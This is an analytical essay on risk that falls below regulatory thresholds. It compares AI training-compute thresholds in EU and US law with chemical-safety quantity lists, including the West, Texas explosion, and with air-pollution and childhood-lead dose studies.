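# Risk left unregulated below compute and capability thresholds in AI law

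## How regulatory thresholds work and what they leave out

A regulatory threshold is a measurable level above which a legal duty applies. Most areas of safety law use them. A chemical plant falls under accident rules once it holds more than a certain tonnage of a substance, a factory needs a permit once its yearly emissions exceed a set amount, and a bank comes under stricter supervision once its balance sheet reaches a given size. Since 2023 lawmakers have also used thresholds for artificial intelligence, usually based on the amount of computing used to train a model. The European Union, California and a few other jurisdictions now require developers to test, report on and secure models trained with more than a specified amount of computing.

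Activities below a regulatory threshold are exempt from the duties it triggers, but some of them are still dangerous. Here, *residual risk* means the risk from the activities that a rule leaves out. Engineers and economists more often use the term for the risk that remains after a regulated party has applied its safeguards. The two risks can move in opposite directions, because a stricter rule lowers the danger at the firms it covers but may push activity towards firms it does not cover.

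### Why regulators exempt small cases

Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A firm has to find out what the rule requires, write the plan and pay someone to keep the records, whether it makes ten units or ten thousand. But the harm the rule prevents grows with the number of units. The legal scholar C. Steven Bradford built a model on this difference. According to AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?*, a summary of his article, he found exemptions for small businesses efficient where compliance has a fixed cost, even if costs and benefits do not rise linearly. Without fixed costs, whether an exemption is efficient depends on the rule.

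Regulators also have few inspectors, so time spent on minor cases leaves less for major ones. Lawmakers sometimes state their motive. California's 2025 AI law, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has the stated aim of tracking the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

The accounting is simple in principle. For each exempt unit, multiply the probability of a harmful event by the size of the harm, then add up the results:

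residual risk = Σ (probability × harm), over all exempt units

Suppose an industry has 10 large units, each with an expected harm of 10, and 1,000 small units, each with an expected harm of 0.2. The total expected harm is 100 from the large units and 200 from the small ones, so a threshold set between the two sizes leaves two thirds of it unregulated. If safeguards then remove four fifths of the harm from the large units, 20 remains there. "Residual risk" here means the 200 from the unregulated small units, although an engineer would use the term for the 20 left at the large ones.

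The exemption may still be sensible, because an inspection at a large unit addresses fifty times as much expected harm as one at a small unit. If each inspection costs the equivalent of 1 and removes all the harm, inspecting a large unit yields a net gain of 9 and inspecting a small one yields a net loss of 0.8. A large residual risk therefore doesn't prove that the threshold is in the wrong place, but it does mean that a regulator can achieve perfect compliance above the threshold and leave most of the harm untouched.

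The same total of 200 could come from a single exempt unit with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a harm of 200,000. This possibility matters a good deal for AI, and we cannot tell whether such a unit exists from the number of units below a threshold or from how harmless the typical one is.

### Kaplow's model of exemptions

The sum above holds every unit's size fixed, but firms take the rule into account when they choose their size. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2017), Louis Kaplow of Harvard University works out the consequences. He assumes that firms differ in efficiency and sell at a given price. The government can observe how much a firm produces but not how efficient it is. Each unit of output harms outsiders, and regulation reduces the harm per unit without eliminating it. Regulation applies only to firms whose output exceeds the exemption level, and these firms pay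 a fixed compliance cost plus a further cost on each unit of output.

In the case that interests him most, firms sort themselves into three groups. The most efficient produce well above the line and accept regulation. Firms of middling efficiency gather exactly at the line, and the least efficient produce below it, as they would have done anyway. If the government raises the line slightly, some regulated firms drop down to it and become exempt, while the firms already there expand. In simplified notation, social welfare changes by

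m × (r·Q − u·E) + Σ (p − c − u)

Here *m* is the number of firms that cut their output to the exempt level *E*, and *Q* is what each of them produced under regulation. The harm per unit is *r* with regulation and *u* without it. The sum covers the firms at the threshold, each of which now produces a little more. The price is *p*, and *c* is the firm's own cost of producing the extra unit.

A firm that shrinks to get below a regulatory threshold causes more harm per unit but makes fewer units, so avoidance can reduce or increase total harm, depending on how much real activity the firm gives up. Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulated firm makes 100 units, and that each unit causes harm of 1 under regulation and 3 without it. If the threshold is 20 units, cutting production to that level reduces the firm's total harm from 100 to 60. If the threshold is 50 units, doing so raises it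 to 150.

The formula does not include compliance costs. The firm at the margin is indifferent between the two regimes, so what it saves on compliance equals the profit it forgoes, and the two cancel. Higher compliance costs still make the firm at the margin a more efficient one, which can raise or lower the best exemption level. From this Kaplow derives several results that contradict ordinary thinking about small-business relief. Higher compliance costs need not justify a higher exemption. The best exemption can be zero however expensive compliance is, if unregulated output is harmful enough. A rule can be worth having even when no firm ends up subject to it, because the largest firms shrink to the threshold and cause less harm. More intuitively, the threshold should be lower where unregulated output is more harmful and where regulation removes more of the harm.

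If the government could also tax regulated and exempt output separately, each at a rate equal to the harm it causes, firms could choose for themselves whether to accept regulation, and the best outcome would follow. Nobody knows how to compute such a tax for an AI model. For AI law, it is more useful to ask how much a party reduces the danger when it changes its activity to get below a threshold.

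### Four routes below the line

Risk ends up below a threshold in four ways. One is *accumulation*, in which many small harms add up, as with the thousand exempt units in the invented industry. Kaplow's introduction gives the real example of small Chinese manufacturers, which were less intensively regulated and contributed so much to water pollution that the government decided to shut many of them down. He adds that lawsuits and fines may also work badly against small firms, since a firm without assets cannot pay for a large harm. Firms exempt from regulation can therefore escape these penalties too.

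A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for the danger itself, as weight does for toxicity. *Proxy failure* occurs when the proxy used in the law misses a dangerous case, such as a light but exceptionally toxic load. Kaplow's model rules this out by assuming that each exempt unit of output does equal harm and that the regulator can count the units.

*Avoidance*, the route his model describes best, occurs when regulated parties shrink, split or reclassify what they do to stay below the threshold. He cites Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, who found that American firms stayed small to escape stricter securities reporting, and research on French labour rules that begin at fifty employees. Parties that split give up little by doing so. If one large unit in the invented industry divides into fifty small ones, the total harm remains 300, but residual risk rises from 200 to 210.

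The last route is *combination*, in which things that are harmless on their own become dangerous together. Simply adding their expected harms no longer works. Two exempt units with an expected harm of 0.2 each add 0.4 to the total, but if they interact, the pair might cause a harm of 5, which assessing each unit separately would never reveal.

The ways that risk goes unregulated can overlap. A company that splits its operations to stay below a threshold adds to the risk that accumulates there. Avoidance is also easier when the threshold measures a poor proxy for risk, because the company can reduce the measured quantity without reducing the risk.

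### Training compute as a proxy

A developer trains a model by adjusting a very large set of numerical parameters step by step in response to data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetical operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimates that one Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take about a thousand such processors running for a year, and reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take about ten thousand. The paper estimates that the computing would cost roughly $7 million and $70 million respectively, based on an optimistic rental price for a newer processor and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

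After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further, often with around 1% of the original compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. On those estimates, an enhanced model at half the EU threshold might perform like an unenhanced one trained with between 2.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should count only the main run's compute but set the threshold with enhanced models in mind.

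Regulators count operations because a model's prediction error falls along a fairly predictable curve, called a scaling law, as developers use more compute. Lower error tends to come with greater ability on practical tasks, which gives malicious users more to work with and leads other people to rely on the model more heavily. These relationships are imprecise. Performance on some tasks gets worse with scale before it recovers, some abilities seem to arrive in jumps, and the danger of an ability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

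Proponents of compute thresholds note that a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not yet exist. Companies that rent out computing can verify the figure without seeing the model's design. Because compute is expensive, the threshold spares small developers. Proponents also argue that it is hard to evade, since with a given method, less compute produces a less capable model. In Kaplow's terms, a developer who trains a smaller model to escape the law also makes it less dangerous, so the avoidance does little damage. This argument holds only while the method stays the same, and the compute needed for a given ability has been falling.

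Because of these features, they argue that compute should serve only as a first filter, which triggers notification, testing and a few precautions. The test results should then decide which safeguards a developer must adopt, so that the more expensive duties depend on a better measure than compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly describes compute as a "simple and clean, albeit imprecise" means of selecting models for closer attention.

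A first filter's two kinds of error have very different consequences. A harmless model above the line goes through testing, and its developer can ask for relief, but a dangerous model below the line never reaches the tests that would expose it. Calling compute "only a filter" is therefore a much better answer to the complaint that thresholds impose excessive burdens than to the complaint that they miss dangerous models. Heim and Koessler's partial reply is that most AI rules, including those on high-risk uses, copyright and liability, should not depend on compute. EU law also lets the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk on other criteria, such as its number of users or the quality of its data. California has no comparable power. Its legislature acknowledged in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose catastrophic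 risk, and left the matter to later legislation.

### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then head of the research laboratory at the model developer Cohere, doubts that compute thresholds select the right models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that a fixed number is likely to fail because the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Better data and training methods substitute for compute, and the compute a model uses while answering can change its risk without adding to the training total. She also points out that the policies in place at the time did not justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other figure.

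Her best-known evidence is that some small models beat large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion, and Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B. These comparisons are weaker evidence about compute thresholds than they look. They compare parameter counts, but training compute also depends on the amount of training data, so a small model can have used a lot of compute. They also compare newer models with older ones, and the leaderboard behind them measures general performance, not danger. Still, they show that the capability of models of a given size has changed quickly, which is enough reason to doubt a permanent threshold.

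Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper based on her essay, adds that a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to game the measure. Cohere has a commercial interest in the question, though the point does not depend on it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the objection and lists three ways to make a model more capable with little or no extra training compute: more computing during use, fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs.

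Defenders of the thresholds reply that Hooker should compare models from the same period. Small models overtake the large models of earlier years, but Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in the GPT-4 period that the most capable language models at any given time have been those trained with the most compute. New dangers should therefore appear first in models above the threshold. Heim and Koessler add that the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually, which gives governments time to adjust the threshold, and that no better measure is available before training.

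This reply is convincing for dangers nobody has seen before, but much less so for known ones. Suppose a certain level of skill at breaking into computers is enough to cause serious damage. The first model to reach that level may well be enormous. Later models will reach it with less compute, and they will be able to do just as much damage even though more capable models exist. Much of the disagreement is about whether a threshold should move with the frontier or stay at a fixed level of danger.

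The laws tend to define their scope relative to the frontier. The EU AI Act defines the relevant capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's yearly review of its definitions, first due by 1 January 2027, is meant to keep them at the frontier. Administrative workload adds pressure to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, which could strain the agencies supervising them. Raising the threshold would relieve the agencies but also exempt models whose abilities have not changed. Hooker's proposal to adjust the threshold each year to a percentile of the models released would have the same effect if compute were the only measure, so her other suggestion, an index built from several measures, is more important.

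### The thresholds in AI law

The thresholds differ in what they trigger as well as in size. In the EU, 10^23 FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose, and 10^25 creates a presumption of systemic risk that the developer may try to rebut. The American thresholds of 10^26, and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, come from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not replaced them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an Anthropic draft as one of several competing proposals in Congress.

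California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, combines a compute test with a revenue test (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). Any developer that trains a general model with more than 10^26 operations, counting its own later fine-tuning, must publish a transparency report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. It must also publish and follow a safety framework if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #148* called the RAISE Act New York's "own version of SB 53". That act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models", April 2026). New York and Illinois are usually said to use the same two tests as California, though differences in wording could matter to a developer close to a threshold.

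| Instrument | Line | What it triggers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Commission guidelines on the AI Act | 10^23 FLOP | Indication that a model is general-purpose, with duties on documentation and copyright | In use |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government on training, security and test results | Revoked January 2025 |
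| US Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | 10^23 operations, mainly biological sequence data | The same reports | Revoked January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency and incident reports; a safety framework for the larger developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations and $500 million, by the usual account | Broadly as in California | Signed December 2025; effective 1 January 2027 |
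| Illinois | 10^26 operations and $500 million, by the usual account | Broadly as in California | State law |

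## Chemical plants: accidents outside the lists and quantity limits

American chemical-safety rules have used thresholds for more than thirty years, long enough for a record of accidents outside them to accumulate. The rules followed a series of disasters, above all the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which quickly killed an estimated 2,000 people. In 1990 Congress ordered two agencies to act. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, issued its Process Safety Management standard in 1992. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which protects the public and the environment, issued its Risk Management Program rule in 1996.

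### How the two rules decide coverage

Both rules rely on a list of substances, each with its own threshold quantity. OSHA's current standard, published in the eCFR as *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, applies to any process that involves a listed chemical "at or above the specified threshold quantities". For anhydrous ammonia, a common fertiliser, the threshold is 10,000 pounds. OSHA also covers flammable liquids and gases as a class, from 10,000 pounds. A "process" includes storage alone, and separate tanks count as one process if they are close enough to be involved in the same release, so a firm can't escape the rule by dividing its stock between neighbouring tanks.

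A covered plant has to run a fourteen-part safety programme, which includes a formal analysis of what could go wrong, written operating procedures and staff training. EPA requires much the same, plus an estimate of the worst possible release and an emergency plan. A plant does not have to do any of this for a substance that is neither listed nor flammable, however much of it the plant holds. Employers have a general legal duty to deal with recognised hazards, but to enforce it OSHA has to prove that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard.

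OSHA chose its reactive chemicals, meaning those that can explode or decompose violently, using a National Fire Protection Association scale that runs from 0 to 4. It listed the substances rated 3 or 4 in the scale's 1975 edition. The association had designed the scale for firefighters responding to emergencies. It measures how unstable a substance is by itself and, apart from water, ignores other substances it might mix with. EPA also considered reactivity but concluded that it lacked the technical information to set a criterion, so it listed substances only for toxicity or flammability.

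### The 2002 count of reactive accidents

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot make rules, examined the results of these choices in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). Its staff searched more than 40 sources, including government databases, technical journals and news reports. They looked for uncontrolled chemical reactions between January 1980 and June 2001 that had caused deaths, injuries, evacuations, environmental contamination or significant property damage. They excluded transport, laboratories, mining and the manufacture of explosives.

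The search found 167 incidents, 48 of them fatal, with 108 deaths in all. More than half of the incidents involved chemicals that neither rule covered. OSHA's standard covered the chemicals in 30% of the incidents and did not cover them in 50%. EPA's rule covered them in 20% and did not cover them in 60%. For each rule, the records of the remaining 20% were too poor to tell whether the chemicals were covered.

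These shares are rough because the Board classified incidents by chemical, as the records seldom gave enough detail to classify them by process. It counted an accident with a small, exempt amount of a listed chemical as covered, which understates the gap. It also counted an accident with an unlisted chemical as uncovered even if another substance had brought the process under the rule, which overstates the gap. Many of the incidents happened before the rules existed, so the figures do not measure how many accidents the rules prevented. They also do not show that unlisted chemicals are more dangerous than listed ones, since nobody knows how many plants handled each.

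Serious accidents with unlisted chemicals were common, and the agencies were badly placed to notice them. OSHA's inspection database contained 70% of the incidents but identified none of them as reactive. Only a quarter of the incidents between June 1994 and June 1999 appeared in the accident histories that plants sent to EPA, which cover only listed chemicals. An agency that relies on reports from regulated plants will underestimate the residual risk, because plants only have to report accidents that the rule covers.

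Ignorance of chemistry explains little of this. In more than 90% of the incidents, published literature already described the hazard.

### Substances that are dangerous together

On the night of 4 June 1999, a truck driver brought a load of sodium hydrosulfide solution to the Whitehall Leather Company in Michigan. The shift supervisor had only ever received one chemical at night, ferrous sulfate, which the staff called "pickle acid". He assumed this was another delivery of it and sent the driver to the pickle acid tank. The two chemicals reacted and gave off hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas that killed the driver and injured an employee.

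Neither chemical was on OSHA's list or rated by the fire association. Lowering the threshold quantities would not have helped, since neither chemical had one. The danger came from combining the two. Such incompatible combinations account for 36% of the incidents in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's data, slightly more than runaway reactions. Only a quarter of the incidents involved a chemical reactor. Most of the others began in storage tanks, drums, mixers and similar equipment, where nobody may have intended a reaction.

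Listing dangerous pairs instead of single substances would soon become unmanageable. The 325 substances in the fire association's list form 52,650 pairs, and the roughly 200,000 chemicals in national and international regulations form about 20 billion. Temperature, concentration and impurities would multiply the cases again. AI law has a similar difficulty with models that become dangerous in combination.

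Adding more single substances to OSHA's list would still leave out many accidents. In 1995 an explosion at Napp Technologies in New Jersey killed five workers who were handling a blend of aluminium powder and sodium hydrosulfite. Water had got into the blender, probably through a mechanical fault. The ingredients were rated 1 and 2, too low for the list, although the company that had ordered the blend rated the finished product 3. Six labour unions petitioned OSHA to extend the list to chemicals rated 1 and 2. The Board later found that even a list of every chemical rated 1 to 4 would have covered the chemicals in fewer than half of its 167 incidents. In most of the rest, the chemicals were unrated or rated 0, which means stable even in a fire.

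The Board therefore recommended that OSHA regulate chemical combinations and process conditions as well as individual substances. One option was to cover any material or mixture whose reaction releases more than a set amount of heat, such as 100 calories per gram. This is a better proxy for danger than a name on a list, but someone still has to foresee the mixture. The supervisor at Whitehall had the wrong chemical in mind, and measuring the right one would not have prevented his mistake unless the plant had also changed how it checked deliveries.

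### The explosion at West, Texas

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertiliser and other farm supplies in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. In April 2013 its wooden fertiliser building contained 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can detonate when fire heats and contaminates it. A railcar on the site held another 100 tons, and tanks nearby held 17 tons of anhydrous ammonia.

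On the evening of 17 April the building caught fire, and about twenty minutes after the first emergency report, roughly 30 tons of the ammonium nitrate detonated. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016), the explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public. Hospitals treated more than 260 injured people. It also damaged more than 150 buildings outside the site, including three schools and a nursing home. Insurance-related losses were about $230 million. The company had $1 million of insurance and filed for bankruptcy, which supports Kaplow's point about lawsuits against small firms.

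Four sets of federal rules are relevant to the site, and they failed to prevent the disaster in different ways.

| Rule | Substance | Amount on site and threshold | Position in April 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA, Process Safety Management | Ammonium nitrate | No threshold | Unlisted |
| EPA, Risk Management Program | Ammonium nitrate | No threshold | Unlisted |
| OSHA, Process Safety Management | Anhydrous ammonia | 34,000 pounds; threshold 10,000 | Exempt as a retailer |
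| EPA, Risk Management Program | Anhydrous ammonia | Above the threshold | Covered, with a plan filed in 2011 |
| Department of Homeland Security, anti-terrorism standards | Ammonium nitrate | Up to 120,000 pounds; threshold 2,000 | Covered, but the company filed no report |
| OSHA, explosives standard | Ammonium nitrate | At least 80,000 pounds; threshold 1,000 | Covered; OSHA alleged serious violations afterwards |

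Neither process-safety rule listed ammonium nitrate. OSHA's omission is odd by the agency's own criterion, because the substance had a reactivity rating of 3. OSHA considered adding it in the late 1990s but dropped the idea because it lacked resources and had other priorities. This was a proxy failure, since the list left out the substance that exploded.

The site's ammonia was exempt from OSHA's standard because the standard excludes retail facilities. When OSHA wrote the standard, it had in mind businesses such as petrol stations, which sell chemicals in small amounts. In later letters, it treated a facility as retail if more than half its income came from direct sales to end users. Farmers are end users, so West Fertilizer qualified even though it held more than three times the threshold quantity of ammonia. The exemption would also have covered the site's ammonium nitrate if OSHA had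 listed it, so regulating that substance under the standard would have required both listing it and closing the exemption.

The Board thinks that coverage of the ammonia might have helped indirectly, because the company would have had to study its site's layout and might have noticed how close the ammonia tanks stood to the ammonium nitrate. That is possible, but EPA's rule already covered the same ammonia. The hazard review in the company's 2011 plan considered toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes, but not fire or explosion.

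The company appears to have broken the other two sets of rules. It held up to 60 times the amount of ammonium nitrate that required a report to the Department of Homeland Security, which learned of the stock only when it exploded. OSHA later cited the company for nine serious violations of the ammonium nitrate section of its explosives standard, including poor ventilation and untreated wooden bins. The company agreed to pay penalties without admitting guilt. Both sets of rules named the right substance and set low enough thresholds, so the failures were in awareness and enforcement.

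OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985. It had cited only 19 other sites under that section since 1974, about half of them outside farming, and none between 1999 and the explosion. Few fertiliser dealers seem to have known that a standard on "explosives and blasting agents" applied to them, and in 1997 their trade association wrongly told EPA that it generally did not. West Fertilizer's owners had corrected other faults when inspectors pointed them out, so a visit might well have made a difference, but it is uncertain how much. The standard allowed bins of treated wood, which still burns, and required sprinklers only where more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate was stored.

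Only the unlisted and exempt substances count as residual risk, and small quantity was not the reason either went unregulated. There is also no sign that anyone was trying to avoid regulation.

### The cost of wider coverage

The chemical industry has long argued that wider coverage would impose large costs for little benefit. In 1996 two trade associations, the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the American Petroleum Institute, opposed the unions' petition on these grounds and added that small businesses would bear much of the expense. The Board's own figures partly support this argument. The incidents it counted caused about five deaths a year across a very large number of sites, and much of the cost of a fourteen-part safety programme is fixed.

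But the burden of a wider rule depends on how the regulator widens it. In July 2015 OSHA narrowed the retail exemption so that it would no longer cover bulk fertiliser dealers. The industry calculated that this would bring more than 3,800 sites under the standard because of their ammonia, a figure that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board repeats. The figure doesn't measure how risky those sites are. Listing ammonium nitrate would probably affect fewer sites, since 1,351 facilities had reported stocks above the Department of Homeland Security's thresholds by March 2014. That count omits any facilities that failed to report, as West Fertilizer had. The burden also has to be weighed against the risk to people nearby, since 19 other Texas facilities with over 10,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate stood within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

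A regulator can also cover many sites at first and then exempt those shown to be safe. EPA already exempts processes from some duties if their worst plausible accident would not seriously affect the public. In 2002 New Jersey was considering a rule for reactive hazards that would exempt a plant if it could show that its material could not cause a damaging explosion. This approach reduces the burden on low-risk sites, although each still has to pay for the analysis that shows it is safe.

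Federal regulators have moved slowly. OSHA put reactive chemicals on its agenda in 2001 and took them off the same year. After the West explosion, it issued guidance for inspectors on storing ammonium nitrate. It also narrowed its retail exemption, but in *Agricultural Retailers Association v. Department of Labor* (2016), a federal appeals court set the change aside because OSHA had skipped the required rulemaking procedure.

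In 2026 OSHA's standard still relies on listed substances and threshold quantities, and EPA is trying to loosen its own rule. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would revise the agency's 2024 amendments. Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements*, a law firm's commentary, calls the proposal "a near-complete reversal" and reports that EPA cites a decline in accidents. On 7 August Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

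Opponents cite their own figures. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 335 reportable accidents with effects beyond the site between 2014 and 2023, and notes that the core of the 2024 amendments had not yet taken effect. Both sides count accidents that plants must report under EPA's rule, so neither figure would include an ammonium nitrate explosion at a site with no listed chemical.

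## Pollution: harm below legal limits and from sources below the size line

Chemical accidents are too rare for their number to show how the danger changes with quantity. Air pollution and lead harm very many people a little at a time, so researchers can estimate how much damage each dose does, including doses within legal limits.

Pollution law uses two kinds of threshold. A concentration limit sets how much of a substance the air or a child's blood may contain before the authorities act, and the residual risk is the harm from exposure below that limit. A size threshold determines which sources are regulated, based on measures such as a factory's yearly emissions or the number of animals on a farm, and the residual risk comes from sources below the threshold.

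### Fine particles below the legal limit

Fine particles are specks of soot, dust and other matter less than 2.5 micrometres across, small enough to travel deep into the lungs. *Air Pollution and Mortality in the Medicare Population* (Di, Wang and colleagues, 2017) examined whether people die earlier at concentrations below EPA's limit, which was then a yearly average of 12 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The study followed all 60.9 million people aged 65 or over in the continental United States who had Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, between 2000 and 2012. Of these, 22.6 million died.

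EPA had 1,928 monitoring stations for fine particles, which left much of the country unmeasured. Di and colleagues trained a neural network on the stations' readings, satellite observations, weather, land use and a simulation of how pollutants move. The network predicted the daily concentration in every square kilometre, and the researchers assigned each person the yearly average for their home postal area. They fitted a Cox model, a standard method for comparing the death rates of people with different exposures. The model adjusted for ozone, age, sex, race, eligibility for Medicaid (a sign of low income) and 15 characteristics of the area.

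Each extra 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter of air was associated with a 7.3% higher risk of death. When Di and colleagues included only the years in which a person's air had less than 12 micrograms of fine particles and low ozone, the figure rose to 13.6%. They found no sign of a safe level down to about 5 micrograms, the lowest concentration they could examine with confidence.

The larger figure means that each microgram removed seems to save more lives below the old limit than above it. Risk still falls as the air gets cleaner.

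More than half of the deaths occurred in areas that met the limit, and a rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that full compliance would have prevented only about a tenth of the early deaths caused by the pollution. The calculation assumes that the association is causal, that the overall figure of 7.3% applies everywhere, and that the baseline is 5 micrograms. Areas below the limit averaged 9.6 micrograms, which implies about 380,000 early deaths over the thirteen years. Areas above it averaged 13.3, which implies about 605,000. Bringing all the areas above the limit down to exactly 12 would have prevented roughly 97,000 early deaths. The real benefit would have been larger, because the measures that states take to meet a limit also clean the air in places that already comply. But most of the harm came from moderate concentrations across the whole country, which a limit that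 affects only the worst places can't reduce much.

The estimated effect of fine particles was also three times as large among Black beneficiaries as in the whole population, so a single national limit leaves some groups at far more risk than others.

### Confounding and exposure error

People in polluted areas may also smoke more or earn less than people elsewhere, and these differences, rather than fine particles, could explain the deaths. Medicare's files do not record individuals' smoking or income, so Di and colleagues checked a survey of 57,154 Medicare enrollees that covered both. Neither smoking nor income was significantly associated with fine-particle levels, so their absence from the main data should not have created a false effect. This is a reasonable answer for smoking and income, but it does not rule out bias from factors the survey left out.

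*Assessing Adverse Health Effects of Long-Term Exposure*, an overview of low-exposure studies that the Health Effects Institute funded, describes a later attempt to address this problem. Francesca Dominici of Harvard and her colleagues extended the data to 68.5 million people and to 2016. They used two ordinary regressions and three methods based on propensity scores, which estimate how likely a person was to experience a certain level of pollution, given their circumstances. Researchers can then compare people who had similar chances of breathing dirty air but breathed different amounts. All five methods linked higher exposure to higher mortality. This agreement makes it less likely that one badly chosen equation produced the result, but propensity scores, like ordinary regressions, can account only for factors that somebody recorded.

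Di and colleagues' low-exposure analysis is also weakened by selecting individual years of low exposure without excluding people who had higher exposure earlier. Someone who breathed heavily polluted air in 2001 and cleaner air in 2010 still contributes the later year, so the earlier damage may show up as a death at a "low" concentration. *Long-term effect of exposure to lower concentrations of air pollution on mortality* avoids most of this problem by including only Medicare enrollees whose air stayed at or below 12 micrograms throughout the study period (2000 to 2016), though their exposure before 2000 is unknown. Mortality still rose with fine particles, as it did with ozone and nitrogen dioxide.

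Deryugina, Miller and colleagues (2016) provide the best evidence against confounding. They used changes in local wind direction, which alter local pollution for reasons unrelated to residents' habits or incomes. They found that fine particles raised mortality among older Americans, with the effect concentrated in about a quarter of them. Their result concerns short bursts of pollution, so it supports the claim that particles kill but doesn't establish the shape of the long-term curve below 12 micrograms.

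The exposure estimates also contain errors. The neural network's predictions were typically off by a little over 1 microgram, and a postal area's average does not account for how much time a particular resident spends beside a main road. Random errors usually make a real effect look smaller. When Di and colleagues used the nearest monitoring station instead of the predictions, the overall figure fell modestly, from 7.3% to 6.1%. Errors that vary with concentration could still distort the shape of the curve, so the finding that mortality rises below the limit is more secure than the finding that it rises faster there.

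Hess and Chan (2025), in *Low-Level PM2.5 Exposure and Mortality in the Medicare Cohort*, challenge the lowest part of the curve relating particle exposure to mortality. They compared 2.8 million Medicare beneficiaries who had died with 27.7 million who had not, within ten bands of exposure. In the lowest band, mortality rose with exposure only among Native American beneficiaries. If this is right, the national curve at very low concentrations may reflect one group's circumstances, such as poor health or poor access to care, and should not be applied to everyone. But the lowest tenth of American exposures lies well below the old limit of 12 micrograms, so the result gives little reason to doubt the harm just under that limit, where many more people live.

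### The American particle standard in 2026

In 2024 EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms. By Di and colleagues' low-exposure estimate, a person whose air improved by that amount would have a nearly 4% lower risk of dying in a given year. Under President Trump, EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington to strike down the rule before 7 February 2026, the deadline for deciding which areas met the new limit. EPA "confesses error" in its motion, which the law firm Mitchell Williams quotes.

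The court refused, and upheld the limit on 26 June 2026 in the D.C. Circuit case *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. EPA* (2026). *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), notes that the judges were unanimous. A group of states has since petitioned the Supreme Court. In the petition, which the Kentucky Attorney General has published, they argue that EPA tightened the limit after a "short-circuited" review when the Clean Air Act requires a thorough one. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about procedure. The limit of 9 micrograms is still nearly twice the lowest concentration at which Di and colleagues saw an effect.

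### Lead in children's blood

Lead is a second pollutant whose harm has been measured across a range of doses, and the level considered excessive has been falling for longer. Before 1970, American doctors considered a child's lead exposure excessive at 60 micrograms per decilitre of blood, a level at which children often had visible signs of poisoning. Health authorities cut the figure to 40 in 1971, 30 in 1978, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. These were levels for concern and follow-up, not legal limits like those for a factory, but they influenced which children received help.

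*Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues, 2005) combined data on 1,333 children from seven studies in the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia to examine the effects of lead below 10 micrograms per deciliter of blood. Each study followed children from birth or infancy, measured the lead in their blood several times and later tested their intelligence. The analysis adjusted for the study site, the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight and a score for how stimulating the home was.

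A logarithmic curve fitted best. In their model a child's expected IQ falls by 2.70 times the natural logarithm of the blood lead level, so each doubling costs about 1.9 points, whether it is from 4 to 8 or from 15 to 30. The loss per microgram is therefore much greater at the bottom of the range:

| Rise in blood lead (micrograms per decilitre) | Estimated IQ loss | Loss per microgram |
|---|---|---|
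| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 points | 0.51 |
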